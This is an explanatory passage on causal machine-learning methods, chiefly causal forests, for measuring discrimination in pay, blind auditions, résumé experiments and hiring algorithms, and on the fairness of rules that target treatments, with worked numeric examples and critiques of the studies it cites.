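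A regression tests only the patterns researchers list in advance, such as whether the gap differs for married people. A forest can find combinations that nobody thought to list, such as long service at a foreign-owned factory. But the regression gives an interval for each pattern, which makes it easier to correct for testing many of them. Chernozhukov and colleagues apply double lasso to a different American survey and test 11 characteristics that might change the gap. The gap seems significantly larger in the Midwest when that characteristic is tested alone, but none of the 11 is significant after correction.

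Choosing whom to compare can matter as much as looking for variation in the pay gap. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) starts from the traditional method, which fits separate linear regressions for men and women. Restricting the data to comparable men and women and making the regression more flexible reduced the unexplained gap by up to 39%.

### What career histories add

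Even a flexible method can't adjust for information missing from the data. In a 2015 American survey, women earned $7.91 an hour less than men. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) attributes most of this gap to pay differences between men and women with the same education and occupation. Among managers with college degrees, for example, women earned $13.77 an hour less. The paper notes that some of this may reflect time out of work to raise children, which the analysis doesn't include.

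*Distributional Random Forests* (2020) uses forest weights to compare whole distributions of pay instead of averages. Women's median hourly pay was 17% below men's before adjustment and 11% below it afterwards. The adjusted gap was wider at higher salaries, a pattern that an estimate of the average gap would miss.

Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, adjusted for each worker's full sequence of jobs. They used CAREER, a neural network trained on about 24 million résumés to predict people's next jobs. They then adapted it to a long-running survey of American families, using 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019.

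A network trained only to predict pay can bias the estimated gap, because it may discard details that differ between men and women but add little to its predictions. One method in the paper therefore uses the R-learner, the approach behind grf's causal forest, to train the network on the difference in pay between men and women with similar histories.

| Adjustment | Women's pay as a share of comparable men's |
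|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Years of experience, education, broad occupation and similar summaries | 88.6% |
| Full job history, three training methods | 90.4%, 90.7% and 93.4% |

The estimated gap therefore falls from 11.4% to between 6.6% and 9.6%. One reason is that managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians, 83% of whom are men, earn more than other managers. A forest given only a person's current occupation would include that difference in the gap.

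Vafa and colleagues prefer the estimate of 93.4% because that model had the lowest error on held-out data, though the difference from the model that gave 90.4% was not statistically significant. Full histories also make overlap harder to achieve, because they predict sex much better than the usual summaries do. The researchers dropped people with propensity scores below 1% or above 99%.

Past jobs are mediators too, so adjusting for them removes any pay difference that comes from discrimination in earlier hiring. Vafa and colleagues say that the unexplained gap is not a causal quantity, although it is estimated with the same mathematics as a causal effect.

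### Blind auditions on a television show

In the singing competition *The Voice*, four coaches listen with their backs to the stage and press a button if they want the singer on their team. *Discrimination and Constraints* (Assamidanov, 2023) uses 11,972 of these decisions from Britain, France, Germany and Australia to test whether coaches favor singers of their own sex. The coaches can't see the singers but can usually guess their sex from their voices.

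The show has an advantage over most hiring records because coaches of both sexes judge the same performance, so differences in talent between singers largely cancel out. The measure of bias is

(men chosen − women chosen, by male coaches) − (men chosen − women chosen, by female coaches)

where each term is a percentage. Suppose male coaches choose 38% of the men and 42% of the women, while female coaches choose 40% of each. The measure is −4 points. It would also be −4 if male coaches chose 40% of each and female coaches chose 42% of the men and 38% of the women. It can show that coaches lean toward the opposite sex, but not whether the male or the female coaches are responsible.

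The estimates range from −4.4 to −5.0 points, depending on the controls. With the most controls, the 95% interval runs from about −9.2 to −0.7. Assamidanov describes all four estimates as significant at the 5% level, but the one with the fewest controls is significant only at the 10% level.

Musical taste could explain part of this result. The men sang more pop and the women more rock, so female coaches who preferred pop would seem to favor men. The analysis controls for genre but assumes that male and female coaches respond to each genre the same way.

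To look for variation, Assamidanov calculated how the choices of male and female coaches differed for each singer, then used these differences as the outcome in a causal forest. The covariates included the order of performance, how often singers had turned the coach down, and the balance of men and women already on the coach's team. Only the balance of the team seemed to matter. Male coaches tended to choose more singers of whichever sex was in the majority on their team, while female coaches tended to choose whichever sex was in the minority.

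The pattern for male coaches may be partly circular, because a coach who likes women's voices will have a mostly female team and also choose more women. That explanation doesn't fit the female coaches. There is no held-out test, and ordinary regressions on separate groups give only weak support. The estimate was −8.6 points for teams with at least three more women than men, and +5.2 points for teams with at least four more men than women. The difference of 13.8 points has a standard error of about 7.8 and is not significant at the 5% level.

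### An experiment with 40,208 résumés

Neumark, Burn and Button published an experiment on age discrimination in hiring in 2019. They sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings for jobs in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. Applicants aged about 50 received 18% fewer callbacks than those aged about 30, and applicants aged about 65 received 35% fewer.

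The 2026 reanalysis by Sariola and colleagues combines the two older groups and uses 38,987 of the résumés. Employers called back 18.7% of the younger applicants and 14.0% of the older ones. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 5.4 that doesn't account for any similarity between decisions on résumés sent to the same employer. This difference is close to a total effect of the age shown on the résumé.

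To estimate the effect for each kind of résumé, Sariola and colleagues used virtual twins instead of a causal forest. They trained an ordinary random forest to predict callbacks from age and everything else on the résumé. They then used it to make two predictions for each résumé, one as a younger applicant and one as an older applicant, and took the difference. Random assignment protects this method from confounding, but the trees still split to predict callbacks, not to separate large effects of age from small ones. The method also gives no confidence interval for each estimate. The forest predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, ranking an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't about 58% of the time. Its estimates for individual résumés are therefore likely to be noisy, and Sariola and colleagues didn't test whether they identify the jobs or applicants with the largest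 effects.

Random assignment also has limits when effects vary. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large résumé experiment that uses linear regressions, gives valid causal estimates of the gap within each type of job. But it can't show why the gap is larger in some jobs than in others, because the researchers didn't randomize job types.

Evidence about a single employer is weaker still. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination by an employer as a difference in the callback rates it would show over a large number of applications. The age experiment sent an average of three résumés per opening. Suppose an employer receives one résumé from a younger applicant and two from older ones, and calls back each applicant with 50% probability, regardless of age. It will call back only the younger applicant 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and so look biased by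 chance.

### Audits of hiring algorithms

Sariola and colleagues also used the experiment to test algorithms that learn from employers' past decisions. A common way to make such an algorithm fairer is to delete unsuccessful older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. The researchers trained a random forest on data balanced this way and compared its false positive rates for the two age groups. The forest seemed to favor older applicants by 3.1 percentage points. After the researchers corrected the test data for label bias, it favored younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favored them by 9.5. Training the random forest on corrected data reduced its disparity to 1.7 points.

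The improvement to 1.7 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method corrected both the training data and the test data. The published procedure may also contain a mistake, because it gives extra callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated benefit from being younger, who should be least harmed by their age.

An auditor with access to an algorithm can test it more directly by changing an applicant's details and running it again. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes replacing sex, race, age and close substitutes for them with the values of the advantaged group, then checking whether the decision changes. On census data, where predicting a high income stood in for advancing an applicant, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed. The study counts people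 as harmed if this replacement changes their decision, so the result shows that the ranking is efficient but doesn't test whether that definition is right. Barach also tested the method on COMPAS data but not on real hiring data.

Correcting the decisions that changed in the test narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because the groups also differ in covariates that count as merit, such as weekly working hours. The test detects only the influence of the details that the auditor changes.

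Within that limit, running an algorithm twice shows both potential outcomes for the same applicant, which no study of human decisions can do. For example, an auditor could submit the same résumé to a language model under two names, repeating each submission if the model's answers vary. The difference between the answers is the effect of the name for that résumé, and the auditor doesn't have to assume unconfoundedness. An ordinary regression forest would then be enough to find which résumés have the largest differences, because the effect is now an outcome in the data.

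## Checking whether a treatment works differently for protected groups

A job center may want to know whether its training program helps women as much as men. The program is the treatment, and sex is one of the covariates, as in the earlier example of hiding authors' names from referees. The audit estimates the program's average effect on women and on men, and compares the two. If the effects differ, statisticians call sex an effect modifier.

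### Why effects can differ between groups

If the center assigns places by lottery, it can estimate the program's causal effect in each group. But it can't tell from the lottery why the effects differ between groups, because the lottery doesn't randomize sex. Suppose the program offers two courses. The skilled trade course raises the chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points and the service work course raises it by 2, for men and women alike. If 75% of the men and 25% of the women take the trade course, the program's average effect is 8 points for men and 4 for women. The effects differ only because men and women take different courses. Rehill and Biddle (2023) recount a similar example by the economists Phillip Heiler and Michael Knaus in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*.

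Effects can also differ when everyone gets the same program. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, suggest two reasons why job-search assistance might help one racial group less. Employers may discriminate against its members, or its members may tend to want jobs for which they lack the skills, which job-search advice doesn't fix. Only the first is clearly an injustice, but a causal forest could produce the same estimates in both cases.

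The comparison also depends on how the auditor measures the effect. If a program raises employment from 20% to 30% in one group and from 50% to 65% in another, the second group gains more percentage points (15 against 10), but the first has the larger proportional increase (50% against 30%).

### Checking the estimates for each group

Averaging the forest's estimates for a group's members can give a biased estimate of the group's effect, because the errors may not cancel out. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for randomized experiments. It compares the model's average estimate for a group with the difference in average outcomes between the group's treated and untreated members. If the model's estimate is 5 points and the experiment's is 8, the estimated bias is −3 points. Dividing this by its standard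 error gives a statistic for testing whether the bias is zero.

They tried this on data from the travel site Booking.com, which had randomly offered a free benefit in half of 37 million user sessions in early 2020. An existing model, which used boosted trees instead of a causal forest, predicted how much the offer would increase each user's chance of booking. They grouped users by country of origin. The model's average effects by country varied much less than those measured in the experiment, because the model had pulled small countries toward the overall average. In the five largest countries, which made up more than three-quarters of the data, the estimated bias was smaller than one standard deviation of the experimental country effects. Among the smallest countries, it ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that range is noise, since the experimental estimates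 are least precise in small countries. The same problem could arise with a small protected group.

Because of this noise, subtracting the whole estimated bias can make a small group's estimate worse. Persson and colleagues show that the best share to subtract is b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. If both are 2 points, it is best to subtract half of the estimated bias. The true bias is unknown, so they estimate this share too. In grf, an auditor can instead average the doubly robust scores in each group.

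When effects are measured as ratios, averaging the ratios within a group can give the wrong effect for the group as a whole. Suppose a group contains two equally common kinds of people, and a program raises employment from 10% to 20% for one kind and from 50% to 55% for the other. The ratios are 2 and 1.1, which average 1.55, but employment in the whole group rises from 30% to 37.5%, a ratio of only 1.25. The paper wrongly states that the simple average is never too low. If the program instead raised employment from 10% to 11% for one kind and from 40% to 80% for the other, the average would still be 1.55, but the true ratio would be 1.82. Weighting each ratio by employment without the program gives the right answer in both cases.

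### How a targeting rule produces unequal access

Even accurate estimates can lead to unequal access if an organization uses them to decide who gets a treatment. Suppose training raises the chance of finding a job by 12 percentage points for people who worked in the past year and by 4 points for everyone else, regardless of sex. The job center gives a place to everyone whose estimated effect is above 8 points. The data include work history but not sex.

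| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worked in the past year | 600 | 300 |
| Average effect of training | 8.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Places under the rule | 600 | 300 |
| Extra people in work | 72 | 36 |

Men are twice as likely as women to get a place, although the forest doesn't use sex and its estimates are exactly right. The gap arises because more of the men worked recently. Adding sex to the forest wouldn't change the result, since the effect doesn't depend on sex once we know a person's work history. Sex would also have a variable importance of zero, so an auditor has to compare the shares of men and women who get a place to find the gap. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*, warn that removing protected attributes from the data can make such gaps undetectable,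 and sometimes larger.

Marketers use the same approach, called uplift modeling, to decide which customers should get an offer. Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, describe automated targeting as very common in firms. Some targeting rules explicitly use personal characteristics. *How causal machine learning can leverage marketing strategies* derives a rule for a retailer's coupons that depends on age, income, marital status and household size. For example, customers whose marital status is known and who had bought no drugstore products would get coupons for ready-to-eat food only if their household had at most three people.

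### Whether the people who would benefit get a place

The job center could defend its rule by saying that training helps more of the men. Kallus and Zhou therefore look only at "responders", the people the program would help, and compare the share who get a place in each group. This share is like the true positive rate of a prediction. It can't be calculated directly from the data, because the same average effect can come from different mixes of people helped and people harmed.

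If the program never harms anyone, the effect equals the share of people it helps. The share of a group's responders who get a place is then

P(Z = 1) × E[τ(X) | Z = 1] / E[τ(X)]

where Z = 1 means that the rule gives the person a place, and all the averages are within the group. In the example, this is 0.6 × 12/8.8 = 82% for men and 0.3 × 12/6.4 = 56% for women. The rule misses 28 of the 64 women whom training would help, compared with 16 of the 88 men.

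But training could harm some people, for instance by taking up time in which they would have found a job. Kallus and Zhou therefore calculate bounds that assume the program harms at most a share B of the people with any given covariates. Their formulas give these results for the example:

| Largest share harmed (B) | Male responders with a place | Female responders with a place | Gap in percentage points |
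|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 56% | 26 |
| 2% | 75% to 84% | 46% to 60% | 15 to 38 |
| 4% | 69% to 86% | 39% to 63% | 6 to 47 |
| 6% | 64% to 87% | 34% to 66% | −2 to 53 |

If the program could harm 6% of people, the data no longer show which group the rule disadvantages.

Kallus and Zhou applied their method to a French trial, with about 7,950 participants, of a publicly run job-training program. They grew a generalized random forest on half the data, used the other half to assess rules based on its estimates, and averaged the results over 50 random divisions. The covariates they list include years of experience and number of children, but not age, sex or nationality. Among responders, they found little or no gap by sex or nationality in the chance of getting training, but those over 26 were up to 10 points less likely to get it than younger ones. The forest was also more likely to rank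 a young person who wouldn't benefit above an older person who would than to rank an older person who wouldn't benefit above a young person who would.

The evidence for this age gap is fairly weak. The program raised employment by only 2.3 points on average, so if it harmed 2% of people, the share of responders would be 4.3% instead of 2.3%. The bounds account for such harm but not for sampling error, which is a serious concern when the average effect is so small.

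### When a person makes the decision

Developers of prediction models often add constraints that make predictions or decisions more equal between groups. Rehill and Biddle argue that these constraints are usually unsuitable for a model that estimates effects to inform a human decision. A causal forest is useful because it finds differences in treatment effects. In their example, a linguistic minority benefits less from a service because nobody has translated it. Equalizing the estimates would hide this gap from the officials who could fix the service.

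They make an exception for models that select participants automatically. Such a model would deny the minority the service because the effect for them is small, and a fairness constraint could prevent that. In practice, a model meant only to inform an official can in effect make the decision, because people tend to defer to software they don't understand and the official may follow every estimate.

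Rehill and Biddle also warn against treating a small effect as a sign that someone deserves less help. A study in Niger found that payments to extremely poor people did more good when they arrived by mobile phone than as cash. If the government extended mobile payments to the whole country, people in remote areas with poor coverage would probably benefit less. A rule that allocated payments by the size of their effect would then exclude these people because they had poor coverage as well as being poor.

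For decisions that people make, Rehill and Biddle define a fair outcome as the one that best matches the decision-maker's own judgment of what is fair. The model is meant to provide accurate information. This definition does not protect against an official who understands the estimates perfectly and excludes the minority anyway, which they consider outside the paper's scope. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence yet on whether effect estimates lead governments to restrict programs.

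### Limiting the gap in an automated rule

Ascarza and Israeli's BEAT method adapts the generalized random forest to use only differences in effects that are unrelated to protected attributes. It is meant to keep some of the value of targeting while giving each group balanced access. They tested it in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

A forest can achieve this by subtracting a penalty from a split's score, Δ, if the two children differ in their share of women. In the job center's data, women make up 33% of the people who worked in the past year and 64% of the others, so a large enough penalty would prevent the forest from splitting on recent work. The forest then could not identify who benefits more, and the center would have to fill its 900 places at random. The table compares this with two other ways of filling them.

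| Method | Places for men and women | Extra men in work | Extra women in work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effects first | 600 and 300 | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| Largest effects first within each sex | 450 and 450 | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| At random | 450 and 450 | 39.6 | 28.8 | 68.4 |

Random allocation gives men and women equal access but puts 37% fewer people into work than the original rule. Even women do worse, because many of the places go to people whom training helps less. Ranking men and women separately lowers the total by only 11% and helps more women, but the center would have to use each applicant's sex, which the law may forbid. The penalty would lower the total less if the data included other covariates that predict the effect and are unrelated to sex.

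*Learning fairer interventions* (2022) also describes a trade-off between fairness and overall benefit. It searches for the best policy within limits on bias against protected groups. Allowing preferential treatment of those groups in some cases could greatly increase the overall benefit.

The correction that Persson and colleagues propose also changes who gets the treatment. If a model overstates one group's effects by 2 points, subtracting 2 from each estimate is the same as raising that group's cut-off from 8 points to 10. They therefore consider a firm that corrects its estimates for reporting but still targets customers using the original ones. This keeps a single cut-off, but the firm no longer reports the estimates it uses to decide who gets the offer.

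### Testing a fairness correction

A correction that equalizes rates between groups can mislead. Sariola and colleagues found this when they balanced callback rates in data from Neumark, Burn and Button's experiment on age discrimination. To see whether more discrimination would make the problem worse, they removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the gap in callback rates had roughly doubled, to 10 percentage points. A random forest trained on balanced data appeared to favor older applicants by 3.8 points in its false positive rates. After the researchers corrected the test data for discrimination, the same forest favored younger applicants by 13.3 points.

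They also tested what happens when age is correlated with a useful skill. They removed résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, which raised the chance of a callback. A neural network trained on balanced data appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points before the correction and younger applicants by 27 points after it.

The 27-point figure probably overstates the discrimination. The correction gives both age groups the same callback rate, which made sense in the original experiment, where the groups had comparable qualifications. In the altered data, more of the younger applicants speak Spanish, so an employer who ignored age would still call more of them back.

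Sariola's *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes a related experiment in which the data were altered to make one group of applicants more qualified. Popular fairness corrections then created discrimination, because they equalized outcome rates between groups whose qualifications differed.
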